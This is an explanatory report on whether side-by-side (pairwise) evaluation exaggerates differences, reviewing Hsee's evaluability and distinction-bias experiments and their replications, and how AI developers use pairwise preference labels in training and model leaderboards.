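# Side-by-side comparison and judgments of quality: does pairwise evaluation exaggerate differences?

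## What is side-by-side judgment, and what would count as exaggeration?

A shopper comparing two televisions side by side can easily see that one has slightly deeper blacks. The shopper pays more for that set, then watches it at home for years with no other television beside it. The household may never notice the difference that decided the purchase.

Psychologists have studied mismatches of this kind since the early 1990s. They matter outside shops too, because much testing involves showing people two things side by side and asking which is better. AI developers do this with chatbot answers on a very large scale. The natural suspicion that such tests exaggerate differences is hard to assess because "exaggerate" can mean several things, and each needs its own evidence.

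### Joint evaluation, separate evaluation and memory

In joint evaluation, a person judges two or more options while all of them are in view. In separate evaluation, the person judges one option with no explicit alternative. Hsee, Loewenstein and colleagues (1999) wrote in *Preference Reversals Between Joint and Separate Evaluations of Options* that arguably all judgments take place in one of these modes or a mixture of them. Car buyers mostly use joint evaluation, collecting several candidates before they decide. Academics tend to take up research projects one at a time, without lining up alternatives first. A house buyer may do both. She first compares the houses on the market, and if she rejects them all, she decides yes or no on each new one as it comes up.

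Someone viewing her ninth house sees only that house but remembers the other eight. She is comparing from memory, which means judging a present option against one experienced earlier. Hsee and colleagues count this as separate evaluation, but in a footnote they distinguish it from the pure form, in which each person sees only one option. This report gives it its own name because memory gives the judge something to compare the present option with. Someone replacing an old television can compare the new one with the one they remember, which a first-time owner can't do.

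Even a first-time owner makes comparisons, though. Hsee and Zhang (2004), in *Distinction Bias*, note that people who see a single option still measure it against a natural zero point or some implicit norm. According to *Weighing the Options*, a Chicago Booth article on experiments by Christopher Hsee and France Leclerc, a buyer looking at one house thinks of the average house in the area, or of a friend's. A buyer looking at two thinks less about the average and compares the houses with each other. The mode of evaluation therefore changes the standard of comparison.

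That change can alter how people judge both options. In Hsee's example, a company offers an employee a free holiday. She would be happy if offered only Paris or only Hawaii, but when she has to choose between them, she notices that Paris has no Waikiki Beach and Hawaii has no Eiffel Tower. Hsee and Leclerc (1998), in *Will Products Look More Attractive When Presented Separately or Together?*, found across six studies that options that are attractive by themselves lose some of their appeal side by side. This effect need not exaggerate the difference between the options, because both may lose the same amount of appeal.

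It is better to treat joint and separate evaluation as ends of a continuum than as two distinct categories. Hsee and Zhang describe three ways a salesperson might help a customer choose between two sets of loudspeakers. The salesperson can put them side by side and let the customer switch between them with a remote control, keep both in the room but have the customer listen to one and write down an overall impression before turning to the other, or put them in different rooms and offer a cup of tea in between. The second procedure presents both sets together, but the customer's judgment is closer to separate evaluation. Even in the third, the customer keeps some memory of the earlier sound. Hsee and Zhang did not test these procedures, but they suspect that the third would best predict which speakers the customer will enjoy at home. Listening at home isn't perfectly separate evaluation either,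 since a neighbour may own the other model.

### What is in view, what the judge must answer, and who judges

Studies differ in the evaluation mode and also in the response judges must give, which may be a choice, a rating or a price. Changing either can alter which option ranks higher. Hsee and colleagues review three experiments that illustrate the distinction.

In an experiment that Hsee published in 1996, participants imagined that they owned a consulting firm and said what salary they would pay a programmer. One candidate had written 70 programs in the required language and had a grade average of 3.0 on a five-point scale. The other had written 10 programs and had an average of 4.9. Participants who saw both candidates offered the experienced one more, $33,200 against $31,200. Among participants who saw only one candidate, the order flipped: the experienced one got $26,800 and the one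 with better grades $32,700. Everyone gave the same kind of response, a salary, so the mode must have produced the reversal. (The explanation turns on evaluability, which is how easily a person can tell whether a value is good or bad when seeing it alone.)

Nowlis and Simonson (1997) held the mode constant and varied the task instead. All their participants saw several products together. Those asked to choose one product favoured cheaper goods, such as a $139 Goldstar microwave oven, while those asked to rate how likely they were to buy each product favoured more expensive ones, such as a $179 Panasonic.

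Bazerman, Loewenstein and White (1992) first demonstrated a reversal between the modes. Participants considered ways to settle a money dispute with a neighbour. One settlement gave them $600 and the neighbour $800, and another gave each side $500. When participants chose between the two side by side, 75% said the first was more acceptable. When they rated the settlements one at a time, 71% rated the equal split higher. Some of this reversal could come from the switch between choosing and rating, because the study changed the task as well as the mode.

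In a pairwise comparison, a judge sees two outputs and says which is better. In a pointwise rating, a judge scores one output on a scale. Studies that compare the two methods normally change both whether the judge sees the outputs together and what kind of answer the judge gives. Anyone who chooses between two options has both in mind, which is why Hsee and colleagues call choice a special case of joint evaluation, while ratings and prices are usually given for one item at a time. A cleaner test would have some judges see both outputs together and score each on a scale, and others score each output alone on the same scale.

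Experiments also differ in design, meaning who judges what. The same people can judge every option, or different people can judge each one. Design is separate from mode, because one person can judge two options a week apart. The neighbour study could report that 71% rated one settlement above the other only because each participant rated both, so those ratings may include some comparison from memory. In the separate condition of the programmer study, each participant saw only one candidate, so the ratings could not include such a comparison. However, different groups may use a scale differently, which adds judgment noise, or variation that does not come from the quality of the thing judged.

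### Four things "exaggerates" can mean

To exaggerate is to overshoot some true size. The four claims below differ in what they take the true size to be.

The most modest claim is that judges detect a difference more often when the options are side by side. Measuring the physical difference shows whether they are right. If a light meter confirms that one television shows darker blacks, and viewers see this only when the sets stand together, then joint evaluation has made them more sensitive to a real difference. They would be exaggerating if they reported differences that no instrument could find, such as between two sets of the same model showing the same film. A tester can check for this by including identical pairs among the real ones. This check helps less with written answers, because two chatbot answers nearly always differ visibly in their wording, and the question is then how much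 the difference matters.

The claim that side-by-side judgment exaggerates differences means that judges rate the same difference as larger when they see both options than when separate groups each rate one option on the same scale. Suppose viewers who see two televisions together score them 8 and 5 out of 10, while viewers who see only one score them 7.2 and 6.8. The gap is 3 points in joint evaluation and 0.4 in separate evaluation. Separate ratings can greatly understate a difference, so the smaller gap is not necessarily the accurate one. Hsee and colleagues cite a study by Desvousges and others (1992) that asked separate groups what they would pay to save migrating birds from dying in oil ponds. The average was $80 for 2,000 birds, $78 for 20,000 and $88 for 200,000. The amounts barely changed across a hundredfold difference in the number of birds, but few people would take that as proof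 that the difference is trivial. Joint evaluation also doesn't always widen the gap. In the programmer study, the two salaries were $2,000 apart when participants saw both candidates and $5,900 apart, in the other direction, when they saw only one. A wider gap in joint evaluation shows that the mode of evaluation affects judgments, but it takes further evidence to determine which mode is more accurate.

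A stronger claim is that people who compare options side by side predict larger effects than actually follow. Testing this means checking their predictions against what people who live with only one option feel or do. Hsee and Zhang point out that the older experiments didn't ask people in joint evaluation to predict how anyone in separate evaluation would feel, so their answers were different but could not count as biased. A prediction can be wrong, however, when someone uses a side-by-side impression to forecast a person's experience with a single option. Hsee and Zhang call the overprediction distinction bias. They illustrate it with a story, not data, about a man who compares two equally expensive sets of loudspeakers in a soundproof room. He finds that the ugly set sounds slightly better and buys it, but soon moves it to the basement because he can't stand the look of it.

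Whether the man used the wrong method depends on what he wanted. Hsee and Zhang advise people to match how they choose a thing to how they will use it. A dress for a party where guests will compare dresses calls for joint evaluation. So does college admission, if the aim is to find the applicants with the greatest academic potential, because nobody's later enjoyment is at issue.

The last claim is that readers mistake a high win rate for a large quality gap. The win rate is the share of pairwise comparisons that one option wins, and the quality gap is the difference between two options on a stated scale of quality. Hsee and colleagues give the example of two applicants to a business school who are identical except that one scored 610 on the admissions test and the other 590. Anyone who sees both files and knows that higher scores are better will favour the first, so the win rate is 100%.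 If test scores are the scale of quality, the gap is 20 points, or 5% of a range that runs from 400 to 800. The judges have exaggerated nothing, but a reader told only that the first applicant won every comparison could easily picture a much stronger candidate. Judgment noise would pull the win rate down towards 50% without changing either score, so a win rate depends on the consistency of the judges as well as on the gap.

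Any of these claims can be true while the others are false. The television shopper may be right that one picture is darker and that it is better, but wrong to expect to enjoy it more every evening. An experiment on what viewers can detect provides little evidence about whether that expectation is correct.

### How AI developers use pairwise comparisons

Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots, use pairwise comparisons both to train models and to rank them. The main training method is reinforcement learning from human feedback. As Liu, Shi and Sun describe it in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), human annotators read two answers to the same prompt and mark the one they prefer. Developers use these labels to fit a reward model, a program that scores answers, and then adjust the language model towards answers that score well, with a penalty for moving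 too far from the original model. A newer method, direct preference optimization, learns from the pairs without a separate reward model. Annotators could give scores or critiques instead, as *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) points out, but developers usually use comparisons, partly because it is often much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one. For ranking, the best-known public example is Arena, a website where visitors enter a prompt, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. According to its *FAQ*, Arena counts only votes cast before it reveals the models' names, and uses a statistical model for paired comparisons to turn them into a leaderboard. Under its earlier name, LMArena, the site claimed that its users' preferences had already changed how models are trained and which ones are released, though it has an obvious interest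 in saying so.

A basic preference label records which answer won, but not by how much. Liu and colleagues add that pairwise data can determine only the differences between scores, because raising every score by the same amount would fit the labels equally well. The comparisons therefore don't show when an answer is good enough. The labels also aren't ground truth. Annotators make them under instructions and time pressure, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that a labeler may reward a confident answer that is wrong. Later training can also enlarge the differences annotators saw. According to *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, with some settings even a small gap in score between two answers shifts a large share of the model's output towards the higher-scoring one.

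Most people who use a chatbot see one answer from one system, though they may remember another system they tried earlier. Arena also offers this kind of conversation, called Direct Mode. It collects users' prompts there, but users don't vote.

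## Why can a preference reverse when the options are seen apart?

In *The Evaluability Hypothesis*, Hsee (1996) explains preference reversals by differences in how easily people can judge each attribute on its own. Students in the programmer study knew what a grade average of 4.9 was worth because their own university used the same five-point scale, but they had much less idea what to make of 70 programs in a language called KY. After naming a salary, the students who had seen only one candidate rated how clear an idea they had of each figure, on a scale from 1 to 4. The ratings averaged 3.7 for grades and 2.1 for programming experience.

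### How the evaluability hypothesis works

The hypothesis applies when each of two options is better on one attribute, and one of those attributes is much harder to judge alone than the other. In separate evaluation, people can't tell whether a value on the hard attribute is good or bad. High and low values therefore make much the same impression, and the option that is better on the easy attribute gets the higher rating. In joint evaluation, people can compare the two values and see that 70 programs is a lot more than 10. The hard attribute then gains weight, while the easy one gains little because people could already judge it.

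This shift reverses the ranking only if the hard attribute matters enough, or the options differ enough on it, to outweigh the easy one. If a reversal occurs, the hypothesis predicts that the option that is better on the hard attribute will rank higher in joint evaluation, while the one that is better on the easy attribute will rank higher in separate evaluation.

In his first experiment, Hsee asked 116 students to imagine that they were studying music and planned to spend between $10 and $50 on a second-hand music dictionary. One dictionary had 10,000 entries and looked like new, while the other had 20,000 entries and a torn cover. *Evaluability (and Cheap Holiday Shopping)*, an essay on the website Read the Sequences, gives the average prices. Students who saw only one dictionary offered $24 for the like-new copy and $20 for the torn one. Students who saw both offered $19 for the like-new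 copy and $27 for the torn one. A torn cover is easy to judge on its own, but few people know whether 20,000 entries is a lot for a music dictionary unless they can compare it with another.

The $8 gap in joint evaluation was far too large to put down to chance. The $4 gap in separate evaluation could plausibly be chance, since a gap at least that big would turn up about one time in ten even if the two groups valued the books equally. The programmer study showed the opposite pattern, with a clear gap in separate evaluation and a doubtful one in joint evaluation. The hypothesis predicts a change between modes, and that change was highly significant in both experiments.

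An attribute can be hard to evaluate even when everyone understands it. Hsee and colleagues give the example of a traveller who learns that a hotel room abroad costs $50 a night. She understands the price, but she can't tell whether the room is cheap if she doesn't know local prices. Evaluability also depends on the judge. An admissions officer may easily evaluate a test score that an outsider can't interpret. Attributes with only two values, such as whether an accountant has a licence, are often easy for everyone to evaluate.

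### How much a judge needs to know

Hsee and colleagues tested what kind of knowledge makes a value easy to judge. They asked 294 students to rate a foreign applicant, Jane, on her potential to succeed in college, from 0 (extremely poor) to 10 (extremely good). Each student saw one exam score for Jane, either 1,100, 1,200, 1,300 or 1,400. Some students learned nothing about other people's scores, some learned only that the average was 1,250, and others learned only that scores ranged from 1,100 to 1,400.

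| What the students knew | 1,100 | 1,200 | 1,300 | 1,400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about other scores | 5.13 | 5.20 | 5.54 | 5.84 |
| The average | 4.56 | 4.71 | 6.40 | 6.84 |
| The worst and best scores | 3.04 | 3.98 | 6.52 | 8.30 |

Students who knew neither the average nor the range rated the best possible score only 0.7 points above the worst, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Those who knew the average separated good scores from bad ones but made little distinction within each group. Those who knew the range spread their ratings of the same four scores over more than 5 points.

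Each of these students saw only one applicant, so separate evaluation doesn't have to flatten differences. It does when people don't know what the values mean. Someone who knows the field well may be able to tell a good score from a mediocre one on its own, so a side-by-side comparison should add less for that person.

### When no reversal should occur

If the hypothesis is right, a reversal should disappear when an experimenter makes both attributes hard to judge or both easy. Hsee tested both predictions.

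In the first test, 98 students priced two televisions, one scoring 90 for picture clarity and 9 for warranty, and the other scoring 40 and 18. At first the students knew only that higher numbers were better, so both attributes were hard to judge alone. The set with the clearer picture drew higher offers both side by side and separately, although the gap in separate evaluation was not statistically significant. Hsee then told the same students that the warranty score was its length in months. The clearer set still drew higher offers side by side, but the set with the longer warranty now drew higher offers in separate evaluation. That gap was not significant either (p = 0.12), but the change between the two modes was significant.

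The second test used machines that play several compact discs, and it gives a cleaner comparison because different students received different information. One machine held 5 discs and had a sound distortion of 0.003%. The other held 20 discs and had a distortion of 0.01%. All 202 students learned that lower distortion meant better sound. Those who learned nothing more priced the low-distortion machine higher in joint evaluation ($228 to $204) but lower in separate evaluation ($212 to $256). The rest also learned that distortion in most machines on the market ranged from 0.002% to 0.012%. They priced the low-distortion machine higher in both modes ($222 to $186 jointly and $222 to $177 separately).

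One sentence about the market removed the reversal. It also left a larger gap in separate evaluation ($45) than in joint evaluation ($36), so seeing both machines did not make the difference look bigger to these better-informed students. Their sense of how good a distortion figure was rose only from 1.98 to 2.53 on the same 1-to-4 scale as before, still well below the rating of about 3.2 they gave for disc capacity.

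Telling people the range of an attribute doesn't remove every preference reversal. Nowlis and Simonson told participants in their microwave study that prices ran from $99 to $299, but the favoured oven still differed between choosing and rating. Evaluability can't readily explain that reversal, because it came from the change of task rather than from whether the ovens were seen together or apart.

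### Less is better

Each dictionary and disc player had some advantage over the alternative. In *Less Is Better*, Hsee (1998) studied pairs in which one option was worth more. He first asked 83 students to imagine a goodbye gift from a friend. Some read that it was a $45 wool scarf from a shop where scarves cost $5 to $50, and others that it was a $55 wool coat from a shop where coats cost $50 to $500. The students with the scarf rated their friend as more generous, at 5.63 out of 6 against 5.00. No group in this study rated both gifts together.

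In one study, students imagined wanting ice cream on a beach by Lake Michigan. One vendor put 8 ounces in a 10-ounce cup, and another piled 7 ounces into a 5-ounce cup. Hsee repeated the study with life-sized drawings and no measurements, this time with the larger serving exactly filling its cup. In the last study, students priced dinnerware in a clearance sale. The smaller set had 24 pieces, all intact. The larger set added 8 cups, 2 of them broken, and 8 saucers, 7 of them broken, for a total of 31 intact pieces.

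| What students would pay | More, seen alone | Less, seen alone | More, seen together | Less, seen together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ice cream, 8 oz or 7 oz | $1.66 | $2.26 | $1.85 | $1.56 |
| Ice cream, life-sized drawings | $1.80 | $2.23 | $2.02 | $1.81 |
| Dinnerware, 31 or 24 intact pieces | $23.25 | $32.69 | $32.03 | $29.70 |

Hsee's explanation is that people who see only one option compare the ice cream with its cup and the dinnerware with a complete set. An overfilled cup looks generous and a set with broken pieces looks defective, while the number of ounces or intact plates is hard to judge. When people saw both dinnerware sets together, the price of the larger set rose by almost $9, while the price of the smaller set fell by only $3.

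An option can even contain its own reference point. In an experiment that Read the Sequences recounts, Slovic and colleagues asked people how attractive they found a gamble with a 7 in 36 chance of winning $9. The average rating was 9.4. Adding a 29 in 36 chance of losing five cents made the gamble strictly worse, but the average rating rose to 14.9. A $9 prize is hard to judge on its own, but it looks large next to a five-cent loss.

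People also supply points of comparison from memory. Hsee and colleagues describe a study by Kahneman, Ritov and Schkade in which participants judged the importance of multiple myeloma (a blood cancer) among the elderly and of cyanide fishing on Asian coral reefs. Side by side, participants considered the disease more important, but in separate judgments the fishing ranked higher. The proposed explanation is that people judging one problem compare it with others of its kind, and myeloma seems minor among human diseases while cyanide fishing seems serious among ecological problems. People consider whether human health matters more than reefs only when they see the two problems together.

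Participants in separate evaluation did not knowingly prefer less ice cream, because each saw only one cup. Hsee expected the effect to weaken when its conditions were missing. For example, people in the ice cream business know what 7 ounces is worth without looking at the cup. Similarly, if both vendors had overfilled their cups, fullness would no longer have distinguished the servings.

### One half replicates better than the other

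Vonasch, Hung and colleagues (2023), in *"Less Is Better" in Separate Evaluations Versus "More Is Better" in Joint Evaluations*, repeated the gift study, the first ice cream study and the dinnerware study with 403 participants. In separate evaluation, the less valuable option did better in all three. They reported the size of the effect as d, the difference between two averages divided by the spread of the individual answers. It was larger than in the original study for the gifts (0.99 against 0.70), but smaller for the ice cream (0.32 against 0.74) and the dinnerware (0.76 against 0.97).

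The joint-evaluation half was weaker. People who saw both ice creams still valued the larger serving more, but the effect was 0.33, where the original had been 0.92. For the dinnerware it was only 0.09, with a confidence interval from −0.05 to 0.23, so there may have been no preference for the larger set at all. (These joint figures use a version of d for answers that come from the same people.)

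These results raise doubts about the theory because the result in joint evaluation was supposed to be the obvious one, since anyone comparing the dinnerware sets can count the plates. In a 2025 talk at SIPS, a psychology conference, titled *Interpreting studies where the main finding replicates but not the control condition*, a member of the replication team suggested that the results may not support the proposed mechanism.

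That conclusion seems too strong, because Hsee's original hypothesis requires only that the hard-to-evaluate attribute count for more in joint evaluation. In the dinnerware replication, the smaller set's clear advantage shrank to roughly nothing, which is a shift in the predicted direction. Wong and Feldman (2025), in *Choice Bracketing revisited*, repeated the programmer study with Americans recruited online and also report support for the predicted shift, with an effect size above 0.29. The dinnerware result counts against the further claim that people will recognise the more valuable option once they see both. It may also show that the experimenter's idea of value was too simple. A buyer who would have to throw away nine broken pieces could reasonably decide that seven extra cups and saucers aren't worth the trouble.

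### Explanations that don't rely on evaluability

Some rival explanations concern what people feel they can justify. According to Hsee and colleagues, Bazerman, Tenbrunsel and Wade-Benzoni (1998) distinguished between what people want to consider and what they think they should consider. In the dispute with the neighbour, people may think they should take the larger payment but want equal treatment. On this account, people are freer to follow what they want when they see only one settlement, because a direct comparison makes it harder to ignore what they think they should do.

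Hsee had argued, in a related idea he called elastic justification, that considerations that are hard to justify have more influence when it is unclear what one ought to do. He applied it to a study by Irwin and others (1993), in which people preferred cleaner air in Denver to a better video recorder when they compared the two, but valued the recorder more highly when they judged each separately. Choosing the recorder is hard to justify when the alternative is cleaner air for a whole city.

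Hsee and colleagues find the want/should account appealing for disputes where money conflicts with fairness, and they leave open whether it or evaluability explains those cases. They object to it as a general theory because it is often impossible to say beforehand which attribute is the "should". An employer, for example, might feel obliged to reward good grades or to reward experience. The account also doesn't explain why a reversal would disappear when people learn the usual range of distortion figures, since knowing that range has no obvious bearing on what they feel obliged to do.

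A more recent experiment is hard to explain with the evaluability hypothesis. In *The Closing-the-Gap Effect*, 273 participants rated how likely they were to buy candy from students who were raising money towards a goal. Participants who saw two students favoured the one farther from the goal, by 5.90 to 4.73. Those who saw only one student gave higher ratings when that student was closer to the goal, by 5.78 to 5.33. The evaluability hypothesis assumes that people know which direction of an attribute is better and that comparison changes only how much the attribute counts, but here the favoured direction changed. Perhaps participants who saw both students felt they ought to help the one who was behind, which would be closer to the justification accounts.

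Hsee describes another explanation, which doesn't depend on ignorance or guilt. In separate evaluation, people value each amount and then add up the values. In joint evaluation, they first take the difference between the options and then value that difference. The order matters because each extra dollar usually adds less value than the one before. Suppose, for illustration, that the value of a sum is its square root. In the dispute with the neighbour, $600 is then worth 24.5 and $500 is worth 22.4, a difference of only 2.1 in separate evaluation. In joint evaluation, the person values the $100 difference at 10, nearly five times as much.

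The neighbour's advantage doesn't change in this way. It is $200 in one settlement and zero in the other, so it lowers the first settlement's value by the square root of 200, about 14.1, in either mode. If the person gives money twice the weight of fairness, the extra money is worth 20 side by side, which outweighs the 14.1 lost to unfairness, so they prefer the larger payment. In separate evaluation the extra money is worth only 4.3, and they prefer the equal settlement. The preference reverses even though this person knows exactly how good $600 is. We would need a different explanation for why a sentence about distortion removed the reversal between the disc players.

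### Which preference is the better guide?

There is a stronger case for joint evaluation when the judge wants the option that is best by some agreed standard. If more ice cream is better, only the students who saw both cups got the answer right. Hsee and colleagues think joint evaluation is better in most cases for this reason. They also cite Frisch and Jones (1993), who asked people about a recent decision that had turned out either very well or very badly. The feature of the decision process that most distinguished the good outcomes was whether the person had considered alternatives. That evidence relies on memory, though, and people may remember a successful decision as more careful than it was.

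The same argument applies to hiring. An employer usually wants the person who will do the job best, but evidence of that, such as a count of finished programs, is often hard to interpret when candidates are seen one at a time. Wong and Feldman note that later studies by other researchers also found that evaluation mode affected hiring, one through candidates' salaries and another through age and gender diversity. Teaching is similar. Hsee and colleagues quote Marsh (1984), who discussed experiments in which students rated slick lecturers with little to say above duller ones who covered the material in depth. Marsh suggested that students can judge expressiveness from one lecture but have no standard for judging content, and he predicted that they would rate content more accurately if they compared lectures.

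The case for separate evaluation is strongest when someone will live with the chosen option and rarely think about the other. Hsee imagines a novelist who has written two versions of a book and asks a critic to read both. Even a critic who shares the readers' tastes may recommend the wrong one, because each reader will see only one version. Hsee makes the same point about a company with two versions of a software application, which could give each version to a different group of customers and compare their satisfaction ratings, or give both versions to one group and ask which is more satisfying. He expects the two tests to give different results. He would trust the side-by-side test to show which version is objectively better, and the separate test to show which will leave customers happier.

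Many judgments can't be checked against an agreed standard or a later experience. In *Preference reversals in ethicality judgments of medical treatments*, Lemli and Landy (2025) asked people to judge how ethical it was to fund cancer treatments that differed in survival rates and in how much patients suffered. Participants gave more weight to survival when they saw the treatments side by side than when they saw them one after another. Survival rates are numbers and probably harder to judge alone, so the result fits the evaluability hypothesis. The side-by-side judgment was not necessarily wiser, because patients' suffering matters too and comparison may have led people to give it too little weight.

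When a preference reverses, both modes of evaluation can mislead. In a study that Hsee and colleagues review, Lowenthal (1993) invented two candidates for Congress. One would bring 5,000 jobs but had a misdemeanour conviction, while the other would bring 1,000 jobs and had a clean record. Participants voted for the first when they compared the candidates, but rated the second higher when they judged each alone. People who saw only one candidate probably had no idea whether 1,000 jobs was a lot. Those who saw both could tell that one figure was five times the other, but the comparison didn't help them decide how much a conviction ought to count.

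Whoever decides whether people see the options together or apart can influence which one they prefer. Hsee advises a manufacturer to advertise against a named rival if its product is better on attributes that are hard to judge alone, and to advertise the product by itself if it is better on attributes that are easy to judge alone. He gives job applicants the same advice about whether to interview on the same day as a competitor. Institutions can also create the problem unintentionally. Hsee and colleagues mention Shafir's argument that people write guidelines by comparing many scenarios, but then have to apply them to cases that arrive one at a time.

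Giving people the knowledge that a comparison would have supplied sometimes makes the choice unnecessary. Hsee did this with the distortion figures, and people then favoured the same disc player in both modes. This works when an attribute has a known range that can be stated in a sentence. It would be much harder with the two versions of the novel.

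## Do people overestimate how much a visible difference will matter?

Hsee and Zhang's *Distinction Bias* opens with a person choosing between an interesting job that pays $60,000 a year and a tedious one that pays $70,000. She sees both salaries when she predicts how much happier the extra $10,000 would make her, but once she starts work, she will live on only one. Hsee and Zhang expect her to judge the effect of the boredom fairly well but to overestimate the effect of the money. She may therefore take the tedious job and be less happy than she would have been in the other.

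Her mistake about the money would be an example of distinction bias, which is easy to confuse with other mistakes people make when they predict their feelings. Happier Lives Institute's *Affective forecasting* (2025) lists intensity bias, which means expecting stronger reactions than one has, and durability bias, which means expecting reactions to last longer than they do. Both can occur when a person thinks about a single event. Distinction bias means overestimating the gap between two outcomes, which a person can do even while underestimating how happy either would make her.

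### Differences of degree and differences of kind

Hsee and Zhang derive the bias from two curves. Each curve shows how good different amounts of something, such as money won or books sold, seem to people.

In joint evaluation, people can see which amounts are better and roughly by how much, so their ratings rise steadily from the worst amount to the best. In separate evaluation, people can usually tell whether an amount is good or bad, but not how good or bad. Their ratings jump at zero, or at another reference point that divides good from bad, and stay nearly flat on either side. Most people are glad to win money in a casino and sorry to lose it, but someone who wins $4,000 may not feel much happier than someone who wins $2,000.

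The theory assumes that people predict their happiness with the joint curve but experience the result on the separate curve. They should therefore overpredict the difference in happiness between two amounts whenever the joint curve rises more between them than the separate curve does. As an invented example, suppose that happiness in joint evaluation equals the amount itself, while in separate evaluation it is −3 for every negative amount and +3 for every positive amount.

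| Amounts compared | Predicted gap in happiness | Experienced gap | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 4 | 2 | 0 | 2 too large |
| −1 and 1 | 2 | 6 | 4 too small |
| −4 and 4 | 8 | 6 | 2 too large |

The amounts 2 and 4 are both good, so they differ only in degree, and people expect a gap that they don't feel. The amounts −1 and 1 are on opposite sides of the reference point, so they differ in kind, and people expect a smaller gap than they feel. Hsee and Zhang conclude that people tend to overpredict differences of degree but not differences of kind. The bottom row is an exception. The amounts −4 and 4 differ in kind, but they are so far apart that the joint curve's steady rise between them is larger than the separate curve's single jump.

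The rule applies to pairs of amounts, so the same attribute can produce a difference of degree or of kind. In Hsee and Zhang's example, returns of 2% and 20% differ in kind for an investor who knows that the average stock returned 11%, even though both are gains. Similarly, a $10,000 difference in salary might be one of degree for most people but one of kind for someone whose sister earns $65,000. This makes the theory harder to test, because a researcher who chose the reference point after seeing the answers could explain almost any result. Hsee and Zhang's main experiments avoid this problem by using obvious reference points, such as zero sales or the line between pleasant and unpleasant.

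### Poems, word lists and grades

In their first study, 249 students imagined that they had written a book of poems and were trying to sell it on campus. One group read about four possible outcomes, compared them, and predicted how happy each would make them on a scale from 1 (extremely unhappy) to 9 (extremely happy). Four other groups each read about one outcome and said how they would feel.

| Copies sold | Happiness, all four outcomes in view | Happiness, one outcome in view |
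|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.66 | 2.18 |
| 80 | 3.34 | 7.14 |
| 160 | 6.26 | 7.57 |
| 240 | 8.54 | 7.86 |

Students who saw all four outcomes expected to be 5.2 points happier with 240 sales than with 80. Among students who each saw only one outcome, the gap was 0.7 points and could easily be due to chance. The pattern reversed between 0 and 80 sales, where the gap was 1.7 points for students who saw all four outcomes and 5.0 for those who saw one. From 0 to 240 sales, the two gaps were more similar, at 6.9 and 5.7 points.

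Most of the disagreement comes from the students' ratings of 80 sales. Students who saw only that outcome were quite happy with it, while those who also saw 160 and 240 rated it well below the middle of the scale. Comparison raised the rating of 240 sales only slightly.

This study compares two ways of imagining a result, since nobody in it sold any poems. The second study also measured real experience. Hsee and Zhang asked about 40 students to compare four tasks and predict how happy they would be after each. The tasks were reading 10 or 25 negative words (such as "hatred" and "loss") or 10 or 25 positive words (such as "love" and "win"). Other students did just one of the tasks and then rated their happiness.

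The students who compared the tasks expected that reading 25 negative words would leave them less happy than reading 10 (3.33 against 4.00), and that reading 25 positive words would leave them happier than reading 10 (6.73 against 6.03). Among the students who did the reading, the number of words made no detectable difference. Their ratings were 4.64 and 4.62 for the two negative lists, and slightly lower for the longer positive list than for the shorter one (6.27 against 6.69). The students who compared the tasks predicted the difference between positive and negative words almost exactly. They expected 10 positive words to leave them 2.03 points happier than 10 negative words, and the difference among those who did the reading was 2.07 points.

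The two longest lists are an exception to the rule. Students predicted that 25 positive words would beat 25 negative words by 3.40 points, about twice the actual gap of 1.63, even though this was a difference in kind.

The students' error seems to have come from comparing the tasks rather than from not having done them. Hsee and Zhang asked other groups to predict how they would feel about a single task without doing it, and these predictions resembled the ratings of students who had done the reading.

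Hsee and Zhang also repeated the poem study with grades in place of sales. A professor had given the book an A, B, C or D, and students know very well what each grade means. They give no averages but report that the joint and separate curves virtually coincided, which fits the earlier findings on evaluability. However, they regard grades as an exception and expect most attributes to be harder to judge alone.

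### Choosing the larger chocolate

The third study tested whether these errors lead people to make worse choices. Hsee and Zhang asked 243 students in China to write about an event in their lives while eating a chocolate. Students who wrote about a failure got a 15-gram chocolate, and those who wrote about a success got a 5-gram one. Some saw both combinations and chose one for themselves. Others chose for fellow students, knowing that those students would never learn about the alternative. Two more groups each received one combination without choosing.

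In both groups of choosers, 65% picked the failure with the larger chocolate. Students who had no choice were much happier with the success and the smaller chocolate (2.41 on a scale from −4 to 4) than with the failure and the larger chocolate (−0.71).

The students who chose for others overestimated how much the larger chocolate would matter and, if anything, underestimated how much the happy memory would. They predicted that the larger chocolate would bring 2.2 points more happiness than the smaller one, but the students who ate it enjoyed it no more than those who ate the smaller one (1.65 against 1.94). They predicted a difference of 2.7 points between the happy and unhappy memories, and the actual difference was 4.5.

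The chocolate ratings are hard to interpret because the larger chocolate always came with the memory of a failure. Students rated the chocolate separately from the task, but a bad mood could have made it taste worse, so the study may understate how much size matters. This doesn't affect the main result, because students chose between whole combinations of task and chocolate, and most picked the one that made people less happy.

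People sometimes choose things they don't expect to enjoy most. Hsee and Zhang describe an earlier study in which most participants said they would choose a large chocolate shaped like a cockroach over a small one shaped like a heart, although most also said they would enjoy the small one more. To test whether something similar had happened here, Hsee and Zhang asked 33 more students which combination would make others happier. Two thirds named the failure and the larger chocolate, so people predicted wrongly as well as chose wrongly.

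Students who chose for themselves did no better. Those who took the larger chocolate ended up at 0.09, while the minority who took the smaller one reached 2.61. This comparison is weaker evidence than the one between students who were assigned a combination, because these students sorted themselves into groups, and those who preferred to write about a success may have been more cheerful to begin with.

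A follow-up with different materials showed the same pattern. The options were a picture of an ugly adult with a 72-decibel noise and a picture of a cute baby with a 78-decibel noise. People who sampled both preferred the quieter option, but among people who experienced only one, those given the baby and the louder noise were happier.

Hsee and Zhang think the problem extends to anyone who decides for other people. A lawyer choosing a strategy for a client, or an official choosing a policy, compares several alternatives, while the client or the public experiences only the chosen one. Good intentions and shared tastes would not prevent the error. They note a similar argument by Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler (1986) about research on fairness. Theorists study fairness by comparing scenarios, so they may focus on details that consumers hardly notice because they meet one situation at a time.

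### One replication succeeds and another fails

Anvari, Olsen and colleagues (2021), in *Misprediction of affective outcomes due to different evaluation modes*, repeated the first two studies with 824 participants from MTurk, an online marketplace for small jobs. The poem study replicated. People who saw all the outcomes overestimated how much the gaps between 80, 160 and 240 sales would matter, but not the gap between 0 and 80.

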